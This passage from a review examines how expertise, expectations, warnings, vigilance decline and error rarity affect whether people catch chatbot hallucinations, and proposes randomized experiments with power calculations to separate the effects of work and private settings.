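Confidence in one's own knowledge may encourage checking. Blanchard and colleagues describe a survey of people in knowledge-based jobs. Respondents who were more confident in their own ability at a task reported more critical thinking, and those who were more confident in AI reported less. In Yun and Bickmore's health survey, people who rated themselves as better at finding and using online health information cross-checked slightly more (ρ = 0.12). They also followed the information slightly more often (ρ = 0.14), perhaps because they had checked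 it or because they felt able to judge it just by reading it.

There are signs of the opposite problem too. *Knowing about Knowing*, a 2023 study by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju that appears in the same review, concludes that an illusion of competence can stop people from relying on AI appropriately. They can reject good advice as well as accept bad advice. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of how people judge financial advice from AI, found that trust was slightly more closely linked to the intention to rely on the advice among people who knew more about finance. They may have had better reasons for their trust, or been readier to act on it.

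Experts may also not know which tasks AI does badly, even in their own subject. Blanchard and colleagues draw this lesson from a field experiment with management consultants, which included tasks the AI couldn't do well. In legal work, for example, a chatbot may give an excellent summary of a law and then invent a case that applies it.

Overconfidence would matter most at the edge of an expert's field, as an invented example shows. Suppose that looking up a false answer reveals the error 80% of the time. An expert who spots 60% of errors just by reading and looks up 20% of the remaining false answers catches about 66% of errors. A beginner who spots 5% by reading and looks up 40% of the rest catches about 35%. Now suppose the expert is at the edge of their field and spots only 15% by reading, but feels just as sure and still looks up only 20% of the rest. The expert then catches about 29%,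 fewer than the beginner. In the think-aloud study, though, people who were new to a topic often didn't check at all, and a beginner who never checks would catch only 5%.

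## How do expectations and warnings affect vigilance?

How often people expect a chatbot to be wrong may affect whether they use what they know to question its answers. Research on people who watch dials or search X-rays suggests that users will miss a larger share of errors as chatbots improve, although they would probably miss fewer in total. Warnings might counteract this. In experiments, general warnings sometimes made people better at telling false answers from true ones and sometimes made no clear difference. Telling people where a system tends to fail has helped on some tasks but not on others.

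### How users come to expect errors

Users can base their expectations on their experience with a chatbot, on its reputation and on how its answers look.

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) explains that people who work with an AI develop a mental model of when it does well and when it fails. In earlier research that the paper reviews, people worked best with AI systems whose errors were predictable and easy to describe. Chatbots' errors are often hard to predict or describe. People also tend to expect an AI to behave like a person, so they can overlook its weak points. Anyone who can explain a poem can count the letters in its title, so a user may assume a chatbot can do both, but DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in its own name.

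Good experiences with one kind of task may make users too confident about another. Suppose a student asks a chatbot 180 grammar questions and 20 questions about page numbers in old books, and it gets 1% of the grammar questions and 20% of the page numbers wrong. About 3% of all the answers are wrong. If checking is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above 5%, a student who expects the 3% error rate on every question will check nothing, even though the page numbers are worth checking. Without checking, the student is also unlikely to find out that the page numbers are less reliable. Something similar may explain why people in F-Secure's survey who used chatbots for many kinds of tasks checked less.

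An AI's reputation can change what people expect from the same answer. In *GAI hallucinations and user dependence*, Liu, Jiang and Pang (2026) showed 546 people the same AI dialogue, labeled either as accurate or as containing fabricated information. People who saw the fabrication label reported less trust. But they already knew about the error from the label, so the experiment doesn't show whether a bad reputation helps people find errors themselves.

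In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated answers from several language models relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. These can be signs of effort in human writing, but a chatbot can easily produce all three in a false answer.

### When people watch for a long time

In an experiment from the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and to report when it skipped one. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. A 30-minute break after the first half hour restored accuracy.

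People also respond more slowly the longer they watch, according to research reviewed in *The vigilance decrement*. *Beyond detection rate* recommends using signal detection theory to study the decline in vigilance, since detection rates alone can hide a change in criterion, which is how readily people report a signal.

It's uncertain how far this applies to chatbots. The decline appears most clearly in simple, monotonous tasks, and some researchers found none in realistic simulations of radar and sonar searches. Most chatbot users also choose their own questions, set their own pace and do other things in between. An employee who approves AI-written replies all afternoon, however, is closer to Mackworth's clock watchers.

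No experiment seems to have measured whether people catch fewer chatbot errors the longer they work. In the main experiment of *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) had 12 people work through 80 AI answers each, with up to five minutes per answer. That is long enough for fatigue to matter, but they varied the task order to keep fatigue from distorting their comparisons, and couldn't fully separate its effect from differences between question sets.

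### When errors are rare

People are more likely to miss something they seldom see. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when a target was present in half of the searches, and 30% when one was present in 1% of them.

Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital screening service's normal work over nine months. Six radiologists later reviewed only those 100 cases, half of which showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers during normal work than in the later review.

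Whether people notice a target may depend on how rare that kind of target is, not just on how rare targets are overall. In a game described in Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal items. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a chatbot user might stay alert to invented citations, which have been in the news, but overlook a kind of error they have rarely encountered.

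People miss some targets because they respond too quickly. They respond faster when targets are rare, and *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that they can correct many of their misses if given the chance. Chatbot users can usually go back to an answer, but they need a reason to do so.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven other remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only one helped people find more rare targets. It used short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also led to more false alarms. If an employer planted errors in AI drafts to keep staff alert, the staff might therefore also reject more good drafts.

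Missing more rare errors isn't always a sign of carelessness. Suppose a reader with a d′ of 2 judges answers without looking anything up, and wants to be right as often as possible. If p is the share of answers that are false, the best criterion (how reluctant the reader should be to call an answer false) is

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

| Share of answers that are false | Best criterion, c | False answers caught | True answers rejected | False answers missed per 1,000 answers |
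|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% | 79 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 46% | 2% | 54 |
| 1% | 2.3 | 10% | 0.05% | 9 |

The reader is equally good at telling true answers from false ones in all three rows, but catches a much smaller share of the false ones when they are rare. The formula gives equal weight to missing a false answer and rejecting a true one. If missing a false answer were 99 times as bad, the reader in the last row should use a criterion of 0, and would then catch 84% of the false answers but also reject 16% of the true ones.

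If newer chatbots make fewer errors, users will probably catch a smaller share of them but miss fewer overall. If the number of errors falls to a tenth, users could miss more than before only if they used to catch over 90% of them. The total harm could still rise if people ask better chatbots many more questions or trust them with more serious decisions.

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether the rare-target effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare, applies to chatbot errors. It might not, because someone searching a mammogram knows roughly what a tumour looks like, while a hallucination can look exactly like a true answer. If the effect does apply, most chatbot experiments make people look more alert than they normally are, because a third or more of the answers in them are often false.

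### A warning beside every answer

A warning that errors are possible can help people tell true answers from false ones only by getting them to check or to use knowledge they already have, because it doesn't identify which answers are false. This seems to have happened in *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024).

In one study, 419 Americans rated the accuracy of 18 answers written by GPT-3.5. Six answers were true, six contained subtle falsehoods and six contained obvious ones. For one question, the right answer was white, the subtle falsehood was pale violet and the obvious one was neon green. About half the participants saw each answer with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

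| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| True answers: average rating out of 5 | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtle falsehoods: average rating | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Obvious falsehoods: average rating | 2.56 | 2.30 |
| Subtle falsehoods rated inaccurate | 25% | 32% |
| Obvious falsehoods rated inaccurate | 48% | 57% |

The warning lowered the ratings of false answers but not of true ones, so it helped people tell the two apart. The improvement was small, and people who saw the warning still missed about two-thirds of the subtle falsehoods. The warning also didn't make people less likely to "like" or share false answers. As in other rating experiments, the questions prompted everyone to judge accuracy, whether or not they saw the warning.

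In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested ChatGPT's own warning on 186 medical students. Each student diagnosed three cases that could fit either of two diagnoses. They then read an explanation, supposedly from ChatGPT, of why the diagnosis they hadn't chosen was correct. Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% of the time with it.

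This experiment can't show whether the notice helped students tell good advice from bad, because the cases were ambiguous and ChatGPT always disagreed with the student. It also found no sign that the notice made students more suspicious, but the estimate is imprecise. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the true rate with the notice could be from roughly 8% to 32%. The students also gave the advice about half the weight that people gave to advice in earlier studies, and Kıyak and colleagues suggest that further caution has little effect on people who are already this skeptical.

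Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a disclaimer with two other aids. They gave 400 people two reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, and two photographs of jars in which to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans. People first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw plain advice. The others saw one of the following:

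- advice with a reminder to verify it;
- advice with words highlighted if the model had given them a low probability;
- advice that argued for an answer without stating it.

The advice was right about half the time on the reasoning questions. The table covers cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer, and rejecting wrong advice counts as a hit.

| | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | d′ | c |
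|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 44% | 34% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Reminder to verify | 56% | 29% | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 48% | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Answer not stated | 63% | 42% | 0.5 | −0.1 |

The reminder helped people tell right advice from wrong without making them much more suspicious overall. The other two aids mostly made people reject more advice, right or wrong. But the reminder's benefit was barely statistically significant (p = .04), and it was the only significant improvement among 12 such comparisons across the two tasks. None of the aids clearly helped people tell right advice from wrong on the jar task. The reminder's benefit could be due to chance, or the reminder may help only when people can reason their way to an answer.

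Any benefit might also fade. People in the experiment saw the reminder only four times, while regular users may see one every day. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning because it is often unnecessary.

### Less trust in AI, but the same influence

Longer warnings can make people trust AI less without protecting them from a particular falsehood. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 Americans. Most read a misleading article, written with ChatGPT, that argued for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. They then said how much they agreed with statements about the theory.

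In the first experiment, some people saw ChatGPT's short notice after the article. The notice had no clear effect on their trust in AI or on their views. Others first read a passage explaining why AI can be biased or make things up. This passage lowered their general trust in AI, but the article influenced them about as much as it influenced people who hadn't read the passage.

The second experiment was a harder test of the idea that people only need to know what kind of error to look for. The passage now warned that AI can invent experts and statistics, and the article contained both, including a fictional professor who had supposedly shown that tax incentives increase innovation by 30%. The passage again reduced trust in AI, but its effect on the article's influence wasn't statistically significant (p = .071).

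A correction after the article did reduce its influence. People read that a fact-check had found some of the article's arguments misleading, along with a brief description of criticisms of the theory. Those who got both the passage and the correction were no longer measurably influenced by the article. But the difference between the correction and the passage was also not significant, so we can't conclude that the correction worked better.

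Spearing and colleagues think that people who read the passage may not have known enough economics to see what was wrong with the article. If so, they were more skeptical of AI in general but couldn't apply that skepticism to the article. The experiments don't show whether any of the measures helped people tell sound articles from flawed ones, because nobody read a sound article on the same subject. A measure that also made people dismiss good arguments for the theory would have looked just as successful. This is a risk because *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* notes that warnings sometimes make people skeptical of information in general.

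### Saying where the errors are

Cabrera and colleagues tested whether it helps to tell people what an AI does badly. They divided 225 people among three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. Some people worked alone, others saw suggestions from a simulated AI, and a third group saw both the suggestions and descriptions of the AI's weak points, such as often confusing two kinds of woodpecker. The AI classified 95% of ordinary items correctly, but in each task it was right on 40% of the items in one difficult group and 20% in another.

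The descriptions clearly improved discrimination only for the woodpeckers and made no clear difference for the other five difficult groups. People who saw the AI's suggestions without a description did worse on woodpeckers than people working alone, and the description removed this disadvantage. In two of the three tasks, people with descriptions were more accurate overall than people without any AI, but they were not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the AI's suggestions in any task. The descriptions also did not change how much people said they trusted the AI.

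The hotel reviews show that people may not know how to use specific information about an AI's errors. The AI was right about only 20% of reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Since every review was either genuine or fake, anyone who read this could have been right 80% of the time by choosing the opposite of the AI's suggestion. The description didn't clearly improve people's accuracy on these reviews, so few seem to have done this.

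A warning about a particular sentence may be easier to use. In an experiment by Kamei and colleagues, people used AI answers and the original documents to answer quiz questions about a fictional company. They got 78% right without highlighting and 84% when the software highlighted sentences that GPT-5, which had also written the answers, flagged as possibly false or unsupported. Using different colours for contradictions and unsupported claims raised this to 88%, although that gain could be due to chance. Adding explanations didn't help further, but people rated that version the most useful.

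These results show that people found more correct information, which isn't quite the same as detecting errors. The results also depend on accurate highlighting. GPT-5 classified 97% of sentences correctly, and people seemed to do worse in a small follow-up test with deliberately wrong labels.

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects, while information about where AI tends to fail looks promising. This makes sense because people who know where errors are likely can check those answers first. The student with 200 answers would receive about six wrong ones, four of them among the 20 page numbers. If the student knew that page numbers were unreliable, checking only those 20 answers would cover about two-thirds of the errors. With only a general warning, the student would have to check everything or choose answers at random.

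But the experiments don't establish that specific information works better. Most tested only a general warning or only a specific one, and they used different tasks. Bo and colleagues tested both on the same questions, and on the reasoning questions a general reminder did better than highlighting words to which the model gave a low probability. The comparison isn't entirely fair to specific warnings, because a low-probability word can be correct. Specific information probably works better if it points to actual errors that people can do something about. It also needs updating, since a new version of a chatbot may fail at different things.

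### Warnings at work, in study and at home

None of these experiments tested the same warning on people using a chatbot for work, for study and in private life. Kıyak and colleagues tested medical students, and Kamei and colleagues used invented company documents, but their tasks and warnings differed too much for a comparison to show whether setting had an effect.

Settings could still matter by shaping what people expect. Blanchard and colleagues note that an organization's branding may make it harder for users to judge how far to trust its chatbot, and that few researchers have studied this. An employee might assume that someone has already tested a tool with the company's logo on it. Bo and colleagues suspect that disclaimers work best for new or occasional users. If so, the same notice could help someone who asks a chatbot about their tenancy once a year more than it helps a paralegal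 who sees it fifty times a day.

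## What experiments could separate these effects?

To test whether people are more alert to chatbot hallucinations at work, researchers could show everyone the same answers and randomly assign the setting, stakes, goal, difficulty and subject. Comparing people who use chatbots for work with those who use them in private life isn't enough, because the two groups ask different questions, use different tools and get different numbers of wrong answers. Three experiments could use random assignment in this way, but each would need thousands of participants, who might not treat a "work" task in an experiment as they would their real jobs.

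### Why work users and private users can't be compared

People who use chatbots for work differ from those who use them for study. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) examines conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, where the youngest users lean towards coursework and older ones towards work. If older people check more because they have been caught out before, a simple comparison would wrongly attribute the difference to work. Many people also belong to both groups. When *Generative AI in Saudi Arabia* (2026) let respondents name several contexts, about half chose work, and many combined it with study or personal use.

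People also use chatbots for different tasks in each setting. In all four countries, writing and technical help make up roughly half of work conversations, health and wellness is a leading personal topic, and science and technical subjects dominate coursework. This difference alone could produce a large gap in the share of errors people catch. Suppose that in every setting, people catch 50% of errors in technical answers and 20% in health answers. If 70% of work questions and 10% of private ones are technical, and the rest are about health, people will catch 41% of errors at work and 23% in private life, even though the setting itself has no effect.

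Tools and error rates also differ between work and personal use. In its January report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) classified 46% of conversations on its public website as work, compared with 74% of the traffic from companies that build Claude into their own software. An employer's tool might show the relevant document beside each answer, or no source at all. On the website, Claude succeeded, by its own assessment, at 61% of software requests, which were mostly for work, and 78% of requests for help with everyday personal tasks, few of which were for work. A failed request isn't always a hallucination, but people who get more wrong answers have more chances to catch one and become wary.

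The stakes of a conversation vary with its subject. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 249,834 conversations from the Claude website, which a language model had sorted into four levels by how serious and reversible a mistake would be. About 24% of legal and financial conversations fell into the highest level, while coursework had the lowest stakes on average. Users took Claude's output unchanged in 21% of the lowest-stakes conversations and 13% of the highest-stakes ones.

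That drop might mean that higher stakes make people more careful, but a contract also usually needs more adapting than a casual answer, even if every sentence in it is true. Shao and colleagues received only totals for groups of conversations, so they couldn't check whether the users who changed the text had found anything wrong with it.

### Two effects of setting

Some participants in Ryser and colleagues' survey said they consistently verify chatbot answers, particularly in academic or professional use. They might do so because mistakes have worse consequences there, or because checking is a habit at the office and at university. Asking whether work makes people catch more errors could therefore mean asking about the effect of higher stakes or the effect of habit.

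The total effect of setting is how much detection would change if the same person dealt with the same question at work instead of in private life, and the stakes changed as they normally do. The direct effect is how much detection would change if the setting changed but the stakes stayed the same. The following results are invented.

| Share of errors caught | Private life | Work | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
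| Usual consequences in each setting | 30% | 45% | 15 points (total effect) |
| Private-life consequences in both | 30% | 35% | 5 points (direct effect) |

The remaining 10 points depend on the stakes, but the table doesn't show how. Mistakes may have worse consequences at work. Or the same increase in severity may matter more there, for example because colleagues would hear about the mistake. If the direct effect is close to zero, a company that wants more checking could focus on who bears the consequences of errors and worry less about office culture.

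Researchers could try to estimate the direct effect of setting from survey data by comparing only work and private questions with equal stakes. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2016) warn in *Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias* that this can give biased results, because it controls for something that the supposed cause affects. High-stakes private questions often come from people in trouble, such as a tenant with an eviction letter, who may be alert out of fear or after talking to a lawyer. Comparing the tenant with a paralegal whose question has equal stakes would then mix the effect of setting with the effects of fear or legal advice. Assigning both the setting and the stakes at random avoids this problem.

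### The same eight answers for everyone

Suppose participants use a chatbot to answer eight short questions about rented homes, such as the date by which a tenant must give notice. The researchers write the chatbot's answers beforehand. Seven are true and one contains a planted error, and each links to the rule or lease it relies on.

Researchers should write a true and a false version of every answer, then randomly choose which of the eight is false for each participant. That way, the results don't depend on one unusually obvious error. The researchers can also measure how often people reject the true version of each answer, which they need to calculate sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c).

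*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), which used prepared answers in an experiment with 604 people, points out that they remove the variation in a chatbot's answers but reveal less about how people use one freely. A live chatbot might give one person a visible contradiction and the next person none. After the experiments with prepared answers, researchers could repeat the most interesting comparison using a live chatbot that plants errors, like the one Liu and colleagues used.

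### Experiment 1: setting and stakes

Participants write a one-line reply to each question. A third read that they work for a housing advice office and are answering a client, a third read that they are doing an exercise for a course on housing law, and a third read that they are sorting out their own tenancy. All three groups get the same questions, answers and reply form.

In half of each group, everyone has a €4 bonus and loses €2 of it if any reply is wrong. In the other half, the loss depends on the context, such as €3 at work, €1 in private life and €0.50 on the course. Comparing the groups under unequal losses estimates the total effect of context, while comparing them under equal losses estimates its direct effect when the loss is €2. The direct effect could be different at other amounts.

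The researchers should base the unequal losses on evidence, since the total effect depends on their size. They could first ask people how much such mistakes usually cost in each setting, then keep the same proportions in the experiment. The participant should bear the loss in every group. If a client bore it in one group, the groups would differ in who loses as well as how much.

### Experiment 2: goal and difficulty

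Half the participants would use a chatbot's answers to choose between two flats, and the other half would judge whether each answer is true. The car experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues lacked this comparison because nobody who saw the false answer was asked only to judge it. At the end, both groups would enter the notice period and costs for each flat, so the researchers could score everyone on the same facts.

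In the easy version of the question, the lease states the notice period in one sentence. In the hard version, a person has to combine three clauses and allow for a public holiday. Checking the answer must be equally easy in both, so a button beside each answer opens an official table with the correct date. Before the experiment, the researchers confirm that using the table takes about 30 seconds and reveals the error nine times out of ten in both versions.

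This design holds two parts of the checking rule constant, how long a check takes and how likely it is to succeed. If people still open the table less often for hard questions, either the difficulty itself must be putting them off or they must trust the chatbot more on questions they can't answer themselves. Asking them at the end how many of the chatbot's answers to the hard and easy questions they expected to be wrong would help tell these explanations apart.

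### Experiment 3: subject and knowledge

Researchers can vary what people know by randomly assigning each participant a 20-minute lesson on either houseplants or the safe use of a medicine. This avoids the problem of comparing different people, such as pharmacists and gardeners. After the lesson, everyone gets answers about both subjects, and half of the planted errors concern points that the lessons covered.

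Errors in one subject might be harder to find than errors in the other. To rule this out, the researchers first show the answers and sources to separate volunteers, tell them that each answer contains an error and ask them to find it. They keep only pairs of errors, one from each subject, that these volunteers find equally often. They should test this separately among people who have and haven't taken the relevant lesson, because an error that looks obvious after a lesson may go unnoticed without it.

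After this pretest, people who look for the errors should find them about equally often in answers about medicine and houseplants. If people in the main experiment catch more medical errors, the likely reason is that medical answers more often make them wonder whether something is wrong. Each topic also needs several different questions so that one odd question can't determine the result, as it could have in the experiment by Warren and colleagues.

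People can't become experts in twenty minutes, so a follow-up with real pharmacists and gardeners could show whether the results hold for experts, provided both groups got answers on both subjects.

### What each explanation predicts

| Experiment | If this is true | Researchers should find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the stakes matter | Work and private life differ with unequal consequences but not with equal ones |
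| 1 | Something else about work matters, such as habit | A difference remains with equal consequences |
| 1 | Work makes people more suspicious but no better at judging | A lower c at work and the same d′ |
| 2 | People rarely question answers unless something prompts them | People judging answers check far more than people choosing a flat |
| 2 | People follow the checking rule | More checks on hard questions if people expect more errors there, and little effect of the goal |
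| 2 | Difficulty itself puts people off | Fewer checks on hard questions, even if people expect more errors there |
| 3 | Some subjects alert people to risk | More checks on medical answers, with or without the lesson |
| 3 | Knowledge alerts people to errors | More checks and catches in the subject of the lesson |
| 3 | Knowledge makes people overconfident | Fewer checks in the subject of the lesson, and more missed errors on points it didn't cover |

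Several of these explanations could be partly true. If people choosing a flat check more when a question is hard, but still less than people judging answers, they may be considering whether checking is worth the effort only after something makes them doubt an answer.

### Recording checks without prompting them

Asking "how confident are you in this answer?" would remind people that the answer might be wrong. Researchers should therefore record what people do and ask about doubts only after the last task. Blanchard and colleagues recommend measuring skepticism, verification and reliance separately, and recording attempted checks separately from successful ones.

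| What to measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Attempted verification | Clicks on sources, searches, switches to another browser tab |
| Detection | A corrected fact in the reply, and an explanation afterwards of why the person changed it |
| Reliance | The false fact in the reply |
| Skepticism | After the last task: "Did any answer seem doubtful? Which one?" |

People sometimes drop a false sentence only because they dislike its style, so the explanation matters. Asking about doubt at the end is also imperfect, since people forget or say they suspected an error all along. The researchers should at least ask before they reveal which answer was false.

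If each participant sees only one planted error, researchers can't calculate d′ and c for each person, but they can calculate both for each group from the shares of false and true answers that its members rejected. The browser extension that Liu and colleagues used could supply much of the other data, because it recorded copying, pasting, deleting and switching between tabs.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) shows why it's worth recording whether people check a chatbot's answers, as well as the final answers they give. In the experiment, 192 Americans with degrees but no medical jobs answered eight hard medical questions. Everyone saw the same eight chatbot answers, four of them wrong, and could open links or use a search panel. Some people saw no sign of how uncertain the chatbot was. Others saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each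 step of its reasoning, or highlighting on uncertain words.

| | No uncertainty shown | Score for each reasoning step |
|---|---|---|
| Opened a link | 55.7% | 31.8% |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | 24.7% |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 48.3% | 48.1% |
| Rejected a right answer | 17.3% | 18.0% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Criterion, c | 0.5 | 0.5 |

People who saw scores for each step checked much less but were about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. A researcher who looked only at the final answers would have concluded that the scores had no effect, and one who looked only at clicks might have concluded that they did harm. The scores may have helped enough to make up for the missing checks, or checking may not have been much use on such hard questions. One participant who reported searching carefully and being very confident got only half the questions right.

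The size of the drop in clicks is uncertain because the published figures don't quite agree. Villavicencio and colleagues say elsewhere that people with step-by-step scores opened links for 12% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, rates that can't average 32%.

Participants who saw no uncertainty reported using a web search on about half the questions, but the log shows searches on only about a third. Some may have searched in a separate window, which the search panel wouldn't have recorded, so it would help to log switches between tabs too.

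Villavicencio and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence in the chatbot on every question, which probably made them more alert. The comparison between displays can still be fair, but people who aren't asked for ratings might reject far fewer than 48% of wrong answers.

### After the first catch

Someone who discovers that the chatbot got a notice period wrong will probably read the next answer more carefully. A broken link can have the same effect, since some participants in the uncertainty experiment took one as a sign that the AI had made a mistake. If researchers plant several errors, the detection rates for the later ones partly measure how people react to finding the first. True answers must also be free of accidental mistakes and dead links.

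The main analysis should use each person's first planted error and include everybody. Analysing later errors only among people who missed the first one can produce a false result, even though nothing has alerted those people yet.

Suppose half of people are careful and half are careless. Careful people catch the first error 70% of the time at work and 50% in private life, while careless people catch it 10% of the time in both. Among people who missed the first error, the careful catch the second 50% of the time and the careless 10%, in either setting. Because careful people catch the first error more often at work, they make up a smaller share of those who missed it there. As a result, people who missed the first error catch the second 20% of the time at work and 24% in private life. Comparing only these people would make work seem to reduce detection of the second error, although the setting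 has no effect on it.

It's safer to compare how often all participants catch the second error, whether or not they caught the first. The result then reflects the effects of both the setting and any alertness from catching the first error. To separate the two, the researchers could tell a random half of the participants, after the first error, that one of the answers so far was wrong. If people who got this message catch the second error equally often at work and in private life, work probably helps mainly by making people wonder whether an answer is wrong.

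### How many people would it take?

Suppose people catch 30% of errors in private life and 40% at work, and each person sees one error. The researchers want an 80% chance of finding this difference (80% power) with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of people they need in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 353

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The products in the second bracket measure how much the results vary by chance in each group, and 0.1 is the difference to detect. A slightly more exact formula gives 356, so the experiment needs about 355 people per group, or 710 in total.

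Smaller studies would usually fail to detect a difference of this size. With 48 people per group, the chance of detecting it is about 18% if each person sees one error. Villavicencio and colleagues had groups of that size, but they showed each person eight answers and planned to detect a doubling of the odds, which would be an increase from 30% to about 46%.

An interaction takes many more people. Suppose higher stakes raise detection from 30% to 40% in private life, and from 30% to 50% at work. The effect of stakes is 10 points larger at work, and to estimate this the researchers have to compare two differences, so chance variation from all four groups adds up:

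n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.21 + 0.24 + 0.21 + 0.25) / 0.1² ≈ 713

A design with four cells would need about 700 people in each, or 2,800 in total, four times as many as the simple comparison. Experiment 1 has six cells and would need about 4,200 people. Researchers with less money could start with the work and private-life settings and leave out study.

Planting more errors per person would save money by reducing the number of participants needed. Villavicencio and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.2 between the same participant's results. At that correlation, one person who sees four errors provides as much information as 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.2) = 2.5 people who see one each, so each group would need 142 people instead of 355. But participants who catch the first error might be more alert for the other three. Planting one error per person is more expensive but measures ordinary alertness more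 clearly.

Showing that something makes no difference is harder still. If only the stakes matter, people should catch errors equally often at work and in private life when the consequences are equal, but a small study could easily miss a real difference. If both groups truly catch 30% of errors, researchers would need about 1,440 people per group to show that the true gap is less than 5 percentage points in either direction.

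### A "work" label isn't a job

People who read that a task is for work may also assume that a manager will read the reply, or that the company has tested the chatbot. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) reports the same problem in research on foreign policy. Calling an imaginary country "a democracy" also changed where people thought it was, so researchers couldn't be sure that people were reacting to its political system.

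Asking participants to think about the country in the abstract didn't help. Adding details to the description helped, but only for those details and closely related ones. Everyone in the housing experiment should therefore read that nobody will review the replies and that the chatbot is the ordinary public version. Dafoe and colleagues also recommend asking participants about things the label shouldn't change. If the work group thinks the chatbot is more accurate than the private group does, the label has changed beliefs about the chatbot as well as the setting.

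Another of their remedies is to build chance into the story. For example, participants could read that the same question came from a client and from their own landlord, and that they happened to open the client's message first. In the researchers' tests, such stories tended to reduce differences in all the background beliefs measured, though they can create other problems.

These remedies may remove most of what makes work different, because they take away the manager, the tested software and the higher stakes. A direct effect close to zero would then be unsurprising, and it wouldn't mean that people behave the same way at the office and at home.

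Paid participants make the problem worse, because even the "private" task is work for someone who earns money by filling in surveys. Many want to finish quickly while keeping the good record they need for future studies. Villavicencio and colleagues accepted only people with an approval rating of at least 95% on the recruitment platform Prolific, and Liu and colleagues warned participants that they might earn less if they didn't take the tasks seriously. These motives could easily outweigh a €2 loss. Researchers should ask at the end how much people cared about making a mistake, since Johnson found no difference in rated importance between the low-stakes and high-stakes groups.

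Experiments should also run screening and attention checks before randomly assigning participants to conditions. Villavicencio and colleagues excluded 83 of their 275 recruits for failing such checks. If one condition bores people more than another, excluding those who fail after assignment can leave groups that are no longer comparable.

The experiments also involve deception. A consent form that mentioned false answers would warn participants, so they can agree only that the researchers will withhold some details until the end. Afterwards, the researchers should show each person the false answer they saw with its correction, and let them withdraw their data. Johnson misled participants about their bonus, then explained this at the end and asked them to confirm their consent again. For Experiment 3, an invented medicine would be safest, because no participant could leave remembering a wrong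 dose of a real one. The lesson would have to introduce the medicine, and the researchers would have to supply the sources.

### Trials in real workplaces and real lives

A workplace trial could study people doing their actual jobs, so they wouldn't have to role-play. Suppose a housing charity has advice teams in many towns. In half of the teams, chosen at random, staff have to explain one of their chatbot-assisted replies to a colleague each week. The other teams carry on as before. The charity's software records how often staff open sources. The researchers occasionally send in questions from invented clients, which lead the chatbot to give an answer with a planted error. Staff replies to these questions go only to the researchers, so the planted errors don't put anyone's housing at risk.

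The charity would have to assign whole teams, because colleagues talk to each other. The trial would then need more people, since members of a team tend to behave alike. With 20 people per team and a correlation of 0.05 between teammates, detecting a difference between 30% and 40% would take 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many people as before. That comes to nearly 1,400 people in about 70 teams, which only a large organization could provide.

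Such a trial would show whether accountability makes employees catch more errors in their actual jobs. To learn whether the same employees are less careful at home, researchers would need to sample each person repeatedly in different settings.

Diaries are one way to do this. In *One Is Not Enough* (2026), participants filled in a short entry each time they used an AI model over four days, recording what they asked, which model they used and why. A similar diary could ask where people were using the chatbot, what was at stake and, at least on some days, whether they checked the answers. Asking about checking several times a day may well make people check more, so browser logs would be a better source for this. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) combined an eight-day diary with random assignment to different tools for learning about a topic. The researchers reviewed the entries daily and took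 precautions against AI-written ones, which are a risk in any diary about chatbots.

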